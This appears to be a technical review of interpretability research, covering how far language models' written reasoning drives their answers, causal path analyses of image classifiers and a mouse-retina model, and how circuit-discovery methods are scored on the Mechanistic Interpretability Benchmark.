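Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The question can then affect the answer through the written reasoning or directly. If most of the effect is direct, the reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, even if it sounds sensible.

#### The placebo patch

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used activation patching to measure the first route. They ran a model with and without written reasoning. In the run with reasoning, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens, one layer at a time, with activations from the run without it. They then recorded how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell.

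Any such replacement might disturb the model, whatever the tokens say. As a placebo, they therefore patched the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning and averaged over several draws. The score for a layer compares the two falls:

mediation index = (fall from reasoning patch − fall from placebo patch) / (sum of the two falls)

The index is 0 if the placebo lowers the log-probability at least as much as the reasoning patch does, or if both decreases are too small to measure reliably. If the reasoning patch lowers the log-probability by 3 and the placebo lowers it by 1, the index is 0.5.

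On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several unstated steps, the average scores over all layers were low. The highest were 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct and 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 0.0014 and Qwen3-4B scored 0. In most models the effect was confined to a few layers, which lowered the average. Two of the eleven models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical entries in every column of the published table, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

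Phi-4 is nearly four times the size of Phi-4-mini-reasoning but scored only 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's training for reasoning, which is plausible but can't be established from one pair of models. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the index was close to zero almost everywhere. On school arithmetic, it tended to be higher for problems that needed more steps.

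A model can rely on its reasoning and still get a low index. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that attention can copy information from the reasoning tokens to other positions in an early layer, after which patching the original tokens does nothing. The placebo can also lower the index, because positions outside the reasoning can include the question. If patching the reasoning and patching the placebo positions each lower the log-probability by 2, the index is 0, even though the answer depends heavily on the reasoning. The placebo helps distinguish a specific effect from general damage, but a fair comparison would need positions that matter less to the task.

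#### Editing the text itself

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited the steps a model had written rather than its activations. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns these steps into the answer. In one, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric as true or false, and the grade is calculated by addition, so changing an item determines exactly one new grade. They corrected wrong steps and introduced errors into right ones, kept the original question in place, and asked the model for the answer again.

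The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer followed from the written steps, averaged over the twelve models in the study's results.

| Task | Written steps | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | marked rubric | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| Checking claims | answers to sub-questions | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| Checking statements against tables | database query | 29 | 48 | 22 |
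| Predicting a program's output | values at each step | 46 | 30 | 23 |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between the "before" and "both" columns, which they put at around 18–23 percentage points on three of the tasks. Their averages match the table if its largest model is left out; with all twelve models, the range is 18–24. They conclude that models treat the written steps as influential context and don't reliably derive the answer from them.

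That gap exaggerates the problem, because "both times" requires two successes. A model that always relied on its written steps but got one calculation in ten wrong would score 90% before the edit and about 81% on both. Comparing the "before" and "after" columns is fairer. Consistency fell by about 6 points on grading and by about 15 on claims and programs, but rose on tables.

The results across tasks fit the idea of two competing routes. A grade depends on adding up the rubric, so the model has little other information to use, and the strongest models followed the edited rubric in most cases. A program's output can be worked out directly from the code. On that task, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, was consistent with its own steps 74% of the time before the edit and 17% afterwards. It presumably went back to the code, which gives the right answer to the original problem but doesn't reflect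 the edit.

Models also followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected errors. Stronger instructions to follow the written steps helped only a little, while training on examples of following edits helped substantially.

When the model passed its steps to an external program that applied the rule, most of the inconsistency disappeared, which suggests that some failures were mistakes in applying the rule. But using the program also removes the direct path from the question to the answer, so the improvement doesn't show that the model would have relied on the edited steps on its own.

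## Findings in image classifiers and a model of the retina

With an image classifier, researchers can compare a path method with *heat maps*, which mark the parts of a picture that mattered most to the prediction. Ahmad and colleagues did this for LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and four larger networks for ImageNet photographs: ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and the "tiny" version of ConvNeXt. These networks consist mostly of *convolutional layers*, in which each node is a filter that detects one pattern across the whole image.

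For each class, Ahmad and colleagues' algorithm works back from the output and labels a node critical if removing its outgoing weights significantly lowers the class score. The algorithm keeps only these nodes. Their supplementary material shows LeNet's graphs for the digits 3 and 8.

| LeNet layer | Critical nodes for 3 | Critical nodes for 8 | In both graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 3 | 3 | 3 |
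| Second convolutional | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| First fully connected | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Second fully connected | 13 | 14 | 5 |

In the convolutional layers, every filter that matters for 8 also matters for 3, and the two graphs differ only in later layers. This is plausible because the two digits are made of similar curves.

### Shrinking the weights by different amounts

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the results depend on how far the algorithm shrinks the weights. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times on the four larger networks, multiplying the weights by values of β from about 0 (complete removal) to 0.5. Of the nodes that appeared in at least one run, 98–100% appeared in every run. The researchers conclude that the method is not sensitive to the choice of intervention.

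The agreement between runs is weaker evidence than one might expect from so many runs, because every run scales the same weights towards zero. Scaling weights in the last layer makes agreement inevitable, and scaling them in earlier layers often produces it too. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, the effect is exactly proportional to 1 − β unless the intervention pushes some later neuron across its threshold.

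Even when a neuron crosses its threshold, the effect tends to keep its direction. Suppose a neuron receives 2 from the node under test and −1 from elsewhere, so it outputs 1. Halving the first signal brings the total to 0, and removing it brings the total to −1, so the neuron outputs 0 in both cases. An effect can change direction only if the node acts along several paths with opposite effects, whose balance shifts with β. The experiment suggests that such reversals are rare, but it provides little evidence about other interventions.

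The published procedure varies only β. A harder test would replace the signals with their averages or with values from other images, a change that has reversed results in language models. It would also use new images for each run or retrain the network from different starting weights.

### Stability under input noise

To compare their method with heat maps, Ahmad and colleagues turned each graph into a map by averaging the filter responses of the critical nodes, usually at the last convolutional layer, and enlarging the result to the size of the image. The next two tests therefore evaluate these maps and don't test the treatment effects directly.

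The first test uses the *Lipschitz estimate*, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. If s(x) is the map for image x, then

Lipschitz estimate at x = max over nearby x′ of ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Ahmad and colleagues made ten noisy copies of each image, divided the change in the map by the change in the image for each copy, and took the largest ratio. A lower value means a more stable map. Their method had the lowest average in every experiment, clearly below alternatives such as integrated gradients.

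No particular value of the measure counts as good. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed it in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) and used it only to compare methods with one another. Such comparisons can also mislead, because a map that ignores the image has a perfect score of zero.

Smoothing also lowers the estimate. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that two methods that average over random variations of an image have a Lipschitz constant of at most the network's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the size of the variations. Doubling σ therefore halves this bound even if the network stays the same. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) showed in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that networks whose outputs change smoothly tend to have stable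 explanations.

Two features of Ahmad and colleagues' method should make its maps stable even if the graph is wrong. The method selects the critical nodes for a whole class in advance, so noise in one image cannot change the selection. It then averages many filter responses at a coarse resolution. The result supports the claim that the maps are consistent, but not the claim that they show the true causes of a prediction.

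### Faithfulness by removing patches

The second test, IROF (iterative removal of features), checks whether the highlighted regions matter to the network. Rieger and Hansen introduced it in *IROF* (2020). It removes whole segments of an image, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that removing one at a time takes away little information. The test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar pixels.
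2. Rank the segments by their average importance on the heat map.
3. Replace the segments with their average colour, starting with the most important, and record the probability of the original class after each replacement.
4. Divide each probability by its original value, plot the results, and measure the area above the curve.

A good map ranks the most important segments first, so the probability falls early and the area above the curve is large. Suppose an image has three segments, and removing them in one map's order lowers the probability to 40%, 20% and then 10% of its original value. The area above the curve is about 62% of the whole. If another map's order gives 80%, 50% and 10%, the area is about 38%.

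On LeNet and on a ResNet18 retrained for small photographs, the causal maps scored higher than most of the alternatives but about the same as *excitation backpropagation*. This older method traces a class score back through the network's positive weights without using interventions. Ahmad and colleagues called the margin between the two "relatively small" in an earlier version of their paper. On ImageNet, all nine methods had comparable scores.

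Ahmad and colleagues emphasise that only their method did well on both stability and faithfulness. But the near tie gives little reason to think that intervening on weights locates the important parts of an image better than a method without interventions. The test may also be too coarse to separate good methods, since any map that covers the main object will lead to its early removal. It also does not assess the order or connections of the nodes in the graph, which a path method adds to a heat map.

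### Masking critical neurons and repairing errors

A more direct test of the graph is to switch off its nodes. Ahmad and colleagues ranked the critical neurons in each layer by their effect and masked a growing share of them. In all four ImageNet networks, accuracy on the class fell sharply before the share reached 20%. Masking half of the critical neurons removed at most 3.8% of a network's neurons on average, so masking 20% of them removed at most about 1.5%.

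The algorithm selects these neurons because removing each one lowers the class score, so some loss of accuracy is expected. The test also shows that the effects carry over to new images and to groups of neurons. It would be stronger with a control that masked the same number of random or highly active neurons. Measuring accuracy on other classes would also help, because masking neurons that the network needs for every class could cause the same loss.

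Ahmad and colleagues also used the graph to repair networks. They either set the noisy nodes, whose removal raises the class score, to zero or cut those nodes' connections to the critical neurons in the next layer. This needs no retraining, and they report that it improved accuracy on the chosen class and corrected some wrong predictions.

The repair can move errors from one class to another. A neuron that lowers the score for "3" may do so because it detects the closed loops of an 8. Masking it would help the network recognise unclear 3s, but could also make it read some 8s as 3s. The published results give accuracy for the class under repair, but a network that answered "3" to every image would also get every 3 right. The test would have to include images from all classes to show a real improvement.

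### A neuron that is active but has almost no effect

Distracting nodes are a problem if the aim is to raise one score, but opposing signals can also be part of how a network computes. In a well-known example from the retina, some cells respond to moving objects but not to the motion that eye movements cause across the whole scene. All motion excites these cells, but inhibition cancels the excitation wherever the motion matches the background, so the cells stay silent during an eye movement even though both signals are strong.

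Liu and colleagues used path contributions to look for similar cancellation in their digit classifier. They selected the neuron whose paths nearly cancel on images of 3 by searching for one that was active on at least 30% of the validation images, had a large average effect on the correct output, and had an effect only weakly related to its activity.

On images of 3, this neuron's paths to the outputs "3", "8" and "9" have about the same total strength. The positive and negative paths balance for "3", but the negative ones dominate for "8" and the positive ones dominate for "9".

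To see how common such cancellation is, Liu and colleagues analysed all 128 neurons in the layer for every combination of digit and output. They added up the absolute values of the contributions and divided the total by the absolute value of the contributions' sum. This ratio is 1 if nothing cancels, and it was about three times as high for paths as for the neurons' outgoing edges. Some increase was expected, because splitting contributions into smaller parts can raise the ratio but not lower it. For example, an edge that contributes 1 might consist of paths that contribute 3 and −2, whose absolute values add up to 5. The finding is therefore the size of the increase, which was nearly the same in three networks trained from different starting weights.

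The cancellation could still be an artefact of the gradient formula, so Liu and colleagues also tested it by patching paths. For each combination of digit and output, they patched all of the neuron's positive paths, then all its negative paths, then all 16,384 paths together, using a black image as the counterfactual input. Each time, the change in the output closely matched the sum of the path contributions. The balance between positive and negative paths also changed little when the baseline was a grey, white or average image. This is good evidence that the cancellation is real for the neuron they tested in this way.

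### How many paths an explanation needs

Liu and colleagues also argue that paths give a sparser description than neurons. To reconstruct the silent neuron's effects on all ten outputs to a cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 means the same pattern), they needed a share of its paths about 100 times smaller than the share of later neurons needed. But there are 128 times as many paths as neurons in one later layer, so the number of paths needed is about the same as the number of neurons.

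The difference between share and number is much larger for the whole classifier. The table shows the share of each kind of unit needed to account for half of the output. The numbers in the last column are calculated from these shares.

| Unit | Total | Share needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 1.6 billion | less than 0.1% | up to 1.6 million |
| Edges between two hidden layers | 16,384 | about 1% | about 160 |
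| Neurons in one hidden layer | 128 | almost 10% | about 12 |

Most of the contribution comes from a tiny fraction of the paths, but a list of a million paths is harder to read than a list of 12 neurons. Paths are more useful for explaining why a particular neuron has the effect it does, where a researcher can group them or look only at the strongest.

### Pairs of attention heads in a vision transformer

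A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Liu and colleagues studied ViT-B/16, which has 12 attention heads in each block, on ImageNet photographs. Following every neuron would take too much computation, so they chose two blocks and sorted the paths by whether they went through a head or bypassed the heads in each block.

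For pictures of pill bottles, the heads of block 5 carried a large part of the output in both comparisons that included that block. In the comparison of blocks 1 and 10, nearly all of the output came through paths that bypassed the heads of both blocks, although these paths could still pass through heads in other blocks. Paths through a head in each of the two compared blocks usually made a small net contribution, often because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled. This pattern held for four classes of object at blocks 1 and 5.

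Liu and colleagues also report that groups of head pairs change sign from one image to the next. They found these groups with *principal component analysis*, which looks for patterns of joint variation. If the analysis subtracts the average pattern first, as it normally does, each group's strength averages zero across images, so it must be positive on some images and negative on others. The sign changes alone therefore don't show that a pair of heads helps on one image and hurts on another. Liu and colleagues make no claim about what the groups mean, and their published intervention tests cover only the digit classifier.

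### Paths in a model of the mouse retina

The retina model is a small convolutional network trained to predict the firing of 36 *ganglion cells*, which send the retina's output to the brain. It receives 30 frames of a natural film and has two hidden layers, each with 16 channels that stand for cell types. Grouping neurons by channel gives each ganglion cell 16 × 16 = 256 paths.

For one cell, the strongest inhibitory paths led to the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory paths. The inhibition appeared just as the excitation peaked, which suggests that it sharpens the burst of firing rather than constantly suppressing the cell. A channel's total contribution would not show this, because the two signals partly cancel within it.

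Liu and colleagues then reconstructed the cell's *receptive field*, the pattern of light and dark that would most increase its firing at a given moment. The sum of the receptive fields of only three paths had a correlation of 0.95 with the full receptive field. This result is for one cell at one peak in its firing.

They also used principal component analysis to group paths that vary together over time. Four groups, which they call circuits, accounted for 88% of the variance in this cell's path contributions. This simplifies the description, but each circuit still contains between 15 and 70 paths that contribute substantially. The 88% describes the model, not how well the circuits explain the real cell. The model's prediction had a correlation of 0.57 with the cell's recorded firing, so it captured about a third of the variance.

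Repeating the analysis on all 36 cells gave a less tidy but similar picture.

| Measure | Median or typical value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and recorded firing | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Variance in path contributions explained by four circuits | 82% | not reported |
| Total path strength divided by net output | 6.2 | 12.8 |

Some of the poor fit comes from noise in the recordings, and correcting for it raises the median correlation to 0.60. A second model trained from different starting weights gave nearly the same circuits for the main cell, so the circuits are not an accident of one training run. The circuits for cells that respond to increases in light were also more similar to one another than to the circuits for cells that respond to decreases. These checks support the analysis as a description of the model. To test whether the mouse retina has the same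 circuits, researchers would have to block the corresponding cells in living tissue.

### Changing the picture instead of the network

The channels and filters in these studies have no obvious meaning, so a path score seldom tells a user which visible property of an image influenced the prediction. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, start with the property instead. They use an image-editing model to change it in small steps, such as making a dog's fur gradually darker, and record the classifier's output at each step. Their score is the average size of the slope:

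property score = average over steps of |rate of change of the output|

A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by about one percentage point per step. Comparing only the first and last images could miss an effect that reverses partway through. For example, if someone's brown hair turns grey and then white, an age classifier might first raise its estimate of the person's age and then lower it, because some young people bleach their hair.

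Because random fluctuations can also give a high score, they shuffled the outputs 10,000 times and checked whether the original order gave an unusual value. They tried the method on three classifiers of cats and dogs, two of which had been trained on pictures in which fur colour revealed the species. The table shows the scores for one picture of a light-furred dog.

| Training pictures | Score for fur colour | Score for background | Darker fur flips the prediction |
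|---|---|---|---|
| Both colours for both animals | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | no |
| Dark cats and light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | yes |
| Dark dogs and light cats | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | yes |

All six scores were statistically significant, even the tiny ones for the background, so significance is again a poor guide to size. On this picture, the fur scores hardly differed between the biased networks and the unbiased one. The difference was clearer across all test pictures of dark-furred cats, with scores of 0.0015 for the unbiased network and 0.0031 and 0.0047 for the biased ones.

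Penzel and Denzler also used the score to identify the images on which an edit would change the prediction. The score was right in 82–84% of cases for the two biased networks, compared with 57–68% for six heat-map methods. This comparison favours their method, because it computes the score from the classifier's outputs during the same edit. The heat-map methods used only the difference between the maps before and after the edit.

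Editing the input is practical because it needs no access to the network's internals and anyone can check the edited pictures to see whether the right thing changed. This check is necessary because some attempts to darken the background in the 2025 preprint changed the animal's fur or replaced the animal altogether. The preprint also points out that a network may never have learned a property the user cares about. If so, an input edit can show that the property has no influence, but there may be nothing inside the network to intervene on.

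Internal path scores also show which route an influence takes through the network. If darkening the fur leaves the output unchanged, the network may not use fur colour, or two strong paths may carry it with effects that cancel. The property score is zero in both cases, whereas path scores could distinguish them. Path scores can also identify which filters to mask if the influence is unwanted. But they don't show what the signal means, and a baseline such as a black image changes every property of the picture at once.

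The two approaches could be combined. Liu and colleagues note that the baseline can be a picture, in which case the path contributions explain the difference in output between that picture and the input. If the baseline were the original picture of the dog and the input were the version with dark fur, the contributions would show which paths carry the effect of fur colour, provided that the edit changed nothing else. Neither group has published this experiment.

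## How path scores are compared, and whether the rankings hold

Researchers usually judge path and edge scores by the circuits those scores produce. They rank the edges, keep the highest-scoring ones, ablate the rest and measure how well the remaining circuit does the task. Comparing scoring methods this way is fair only if everything except the scores stays the same.

### What has to stay the same

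Two studies can give different results for the same scores if they differ in any of these choices:

- *The graph.* Keeping an attention head also keeps every edge that leaves it, so a circuit of ten heads can be larger than one of a hundred edges. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore converts every circuit to a number of edges. A whole node counts as all its outgoing edges, and half of a node's neurons count as half of those edges.
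- *The counterfactual input.* In the two-name task, replacing a name with a random one turns the question into why the model prefers the right name to a random name. That is narrower than asking why it produces the right name at all.
- *The output measure.* The logit difference between two names ignores every other word the model might predict, while the KL divergence takes all of them into account.
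- *The ablation.* The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small looks much less faithful when values from single counterfactual prompts, instead of averages, replace the other heads.
- *The number of edges kept.* A larger circuit usually reproduces more of the behaviour.

Ranking edges by signed score favours those that help the right answer, while ranking by absolute score also keeps those that oppose it.

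### Faithfulness as a difference and as a ratio

Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the gap between the full model M and the circuit C:

gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

Here F is the average logit difference, and a gap of zero is best. The 26-head circuit had a gap of 0.46, or 13% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. On a task where the full model's logit difference was only 0.5, the same gap would be 92%, so gaps are hard to compare across tasks.

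*MIB* uses a ratio instead:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A ratio of 0 means the circuit does no better than the ablated network, and 1 means it matches the full network.

The gap and the ratio can rank circuits differently. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full network and 0 in the ablated one. A circuit that reaches 3 has a gap of 1 and a ratio of 0.75, while one that reaches 6 has a gap of 2 and a ratio of 1.5. The first is closer to the full network, but the second looks better if a higher ratio counts as an improvement. The second may have reached 6 by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2.

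The ratio also becomes unstable when ablating everything barely changes the score. If the full network scores 1.0 and the fully ablated network scores 0.9, a circuit that scores 1.1 has a ratio of 2.

A third version compares whole output distributions. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small and scored each circuit by

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the circuit's divergence from the full model and KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every edge. This score cannot exceed 1, so overshooting lowers it. Khadka compares sizes only between circuits of similar faithfulness. On a task that requires a pronoun of the right gender, for example, the agent first found a circuit with 628 edges and a score of 0.997. After brief further training on the task, it found one with 390 edges and a score of 0.995.

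As a control, Khadka replaced each circuit with a random subgraph of the same size, and faithfulness fell to 0.00 on all seven tasks held out from training. The circuits' size alone therefore does not explain their faithfulness. This control is easy to beat, though, because the circuits contained less than 4% of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and a random selection that sparse probably leaves few useful routes intact. Drawing the random edges from the 3,000 high-scoring candidates the agent chose from would be a harder test.

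### Testing circuits for missing and unnecessary parts

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical subcircuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful.

Their *completeness* test, which removes the same set of nodes K from the circuit and the full model, looks for such omissions. (It has nothing to do with the property that scores add up to the change in the output.)

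incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The score should be small for every K inside the circuit. In the example, removing the one known subcircuit leaves the circuit empty, but the full model still works through the other copy, so the score is large.

The *minimality* test looks for unnecessary nodes. For each node v in the circuit, there should be some K whose removal makes v matter:

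minimality score of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every part of the 26-head circuit passed, with a score of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This test is lenient because 1% is only about 0.04 and the researchers could search for a K that gave each part a high enough score. The completeness test is much stricter because it has to hold for every K. The greedy search found large gaps in the 26-head circuit and similarly large ones in the simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads, so the hardest version of the completeness test didn't distinguish the two circuits.

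Circuits of very different sizes can pass even when every subset is tested. In the four-path network (c = ab and d = a + b − c), consider a reference input of all ones and a counterfactual input of all zeros. The edge a → d alone outputs 1, like the full network. Removing that edge lowers the output to 0 in both the circuit and the full network, where b → d still adds 1 and c → d subtracts 1. The one-edge circuit is therefore faithful, complete and minimal. The full five-edge network is too, because removing any one edge changes its output by 1.

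Shi and colleagues turned faithfulness and minimality into formal tests in 2024, as Zhang and Wang note. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the same study found that removing every edge of GPT-2 small harmed performance on the two-name task less than removing only the circuit's edges. Adding edges to a circuit can therefore make it worse, and a comparison at a single size can mislead.

### One number for many circuit sizes

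*MIB* avoids choosing a size by measuring faithfulness at many sizes. If C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the benchmark calculates two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the *integrated circuit performance ratio*, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the *integrated circuit–model distance*, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR rewards finding components that help the model do the task, while CMD rewards matching the full model, including the components that hurt its performance.

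The four-path network shows how they can disagree. Ranking A adds the two direct edges (a → d and b → d) first, then a → c, b → c and c → d. Ranking B adds a → d, a → c, b → c, b → d and c → d, in that order.

| Edges kept | Faithfulness, ranking A | Faithfulness, ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| CPR | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| CMD | 0.7 | 0.3 |

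Ranking A scores better on CPR because its circuits overshoot the full network's performance, while ranking B scores better on CMD because its circuits stay closer to that performance. If no circuit overshot, CMD would equal 1 minus CPR, so the same ranking would always score better on both measures.

The choice of circuit sizes also affects the results. The benchmark uses ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and joins the points with straight lines. Half of the area therefore comes from circuits that keep at least half of the edges, and less than 1% comes from circuits that keep 1% or less. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole network gets a CMD of about 0.75, close to the 0.68–0.75 that random scores get on the benchmark.

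Small differences near zero can therefore matter. A method that first finds a perfect circuit with 2% of the edges would get a CMD of about 0.01, and one that needs 5% would get about 0.03. The second circuit is two and a half times as large, yet the scores differ by only 0.02.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The circuit part of *MIB* covers the two-name task, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. It tests GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), each only on tasks it can do reasonably well. A small transformer with a planted two-name circuit is scored separately by AUROC. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual. The final scores come from prompts that entrants cannot see, which for the two-name task contain new names and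 objects.

In the original 2025 results, EAP-IG did best on average by both CPR and CMD. Plain EAP and a method that learns a mask over many edges at once were competitive. Methods that score whole nodes did much worse, partly because including a node adds so many edges. *Information flow routes*, which involves no intervention, keeps an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. *MIB* describes it as significantly better than random in most cases, but on CMD it was slightly worse than random in three of eleven combinations of model and task.

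Exact edge patching measures directly what EAP only estimates, but it did not always rank first. Its CMD on the two-name task was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. It was run on fewer examples because each run takes so long, and *MIB* suggests that this may have hurt its results. Another explanation is that the separate effects of edges don't predict what happens when many of them are ablated together.

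#### The 2025 shared task

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report what happened when outside teams competed on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit methods:

- One team combined several methods. Its best entry, a *hybrid ensemble*, averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask.
- Another kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how the edges are selected. It recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the training data and discarded edges whose sign was inconsistent. It then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges, and chose the set with an optimisation program instead of simply taking the top of the list.
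- The third entered a path method, *Isolating Path Effects* (IPE), which removes or replaces the signal along one complete path from input to output.

The table gives results on the two-name task, including exact edge patching from the original benchmark.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | not listed | not listed |
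| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| IPE (paths) | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, because the ranking depends on the measure. The hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR on all three combinations where it was tested. The improved selection was among the best on CMD for most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain EAP. That test set has only 50 questions, and the published tables don't include margins of error.

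EAP-IG's CPR and CMD scores on GPT-2 can't describe the same circuits. For any one faithfulness curve, CPR is at most 1 plus CMD, yet EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. This is probably because the benchmark selects edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. A method that does well on both measures has therefore produced two good sets of circuits, but not necessarily one circuit that is good in both ways.

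The results for IPE are the most direct evidence on path scores. IPE was among the best methods on GPT-2, but its CMD on Qwen-2.5 was close to random. The comparison also puts path methods at a disadvantage because entrants have to submit nodes and edges rather than paths. When the chosen paths cross, their edges also form paths that the method did not choose.

#### Results from 2026

Benchmark results for newer methods are mostly self-reported. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which changes the rules of the backward pass, on Llama-3.1. Averaged over three runs, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. The figures for the other methods came from the original benchmark paper.

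*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its method, JuntaLearner, with the earlier MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task, using the public test prompts. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot, but JuntaLearner had the better (lower) CMD. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, which gives average CMDs of about 0.24 and 0.92. MAttr's average is worse than random scores typically get, so the choice between CPR and CMD can determine whether a method looks like an advance or a failure.

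### Rankings that change with the data

Even with one method and one measure, the scores depend on which prompts the researcher uses. The team that improved edge selection in the shared task found that EAP-IG gives some edges a positive score on one sample and a negative score on another from the same task. Zhang and Wang cite a study by Méloux and colleagues that documents similar instability when the prompts or the method's settings change. An edge whose score changes sign could have a real effect that depends on the prompt, or a small average effect that is hard to measure. Discarding the edge makes the circuit more stable either way, but if the effect depends on the prompt, the circuit loses part of the mechanism.

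In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found with compiled programs that a method's apparent accuracy also depends on the type of ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar dependence on whether the analyst patches by noising or denoising.

Every attention head was ranked by its noising effect (NIE) and by its denoising effect (PIE), and the two rankings were compared using the Spearman correlation. This is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

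| Task in GPT-2 small | Difference between the two prompts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Two names, exchanged | the two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | not described in detail | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | a more substantial change | 0.513 |
| Two names, replaced | three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Most of this spread is consistent with the researchers' upper bound on the interaction effect (INT), the difference between NIE and PIE. The bound is low when the two inputs produce similar activations or when the rest of the network is nearly linear between those activations. Switching one word from singular to plural barely changes the activations, so INT is small and the two rankings nearly match. When the researchers gradually moved six heads in GPT-2 small from their reference values to their counterfactual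 values, the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

Comparing different tasks gives only weak evidence for this explanation, because the tasks differ in more than how similar their prompts are. A comparison within the two-name task is better because the model and reference prompts stay the same, and the correlation still falls sharply when unrelated names replace the exchanged ones.

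The correlation is lower still in some larger models: 0.15 for the two-name task with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL. Either larger movements or sharper curvature could cause this, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone. A low correlation can exaggerate the practical disagreement because it gives every head equal weight. Hundreds of heads with tiny effects can change places without affecting which heads enter the circuit. In GPT-2 small, though, the rankings differ even at the top. The head with the largest PIE ranks only twelfth by NIE.

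A researcher could get consistent rankings by choosing very similar prompts, but those rankings could still be inaccurate. For example, exchanging the two names hides the heads that detect repetition.

### Intervals that allow for repeated checking

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (CIF) deals with uncertainty from testing only some of the possible prompts and interventions. A typical study tests a few thousand and reports one average. The researcher may look at the results after 100, 500 and 1,000 tests, stop when they seem good enough, or search for failures along the way. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher looks at the results once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the researcher computes a new interval at each look, the chance that at least one misses the true average is higher than 5%.

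CIF replaces the single interval with a *confidence sequence*, which gives an interval after every test. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ among the looks:

half-width after n tests = √(ln(2/δ_n) / 2n), with δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

The δ_n sum to δ over all n. For scores between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the interval's half-width after 2,000 tests is 0.070. An interval of the same type for one planned look would have a half-width of 0.030, so allowing repeated looks more than doubles the interval's width.

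A second version recovers most of this loss by taking account of how much the scores vary. For each possible average m, it starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m:

money after n tests = Π (1 + λ_t (Y_t − m))

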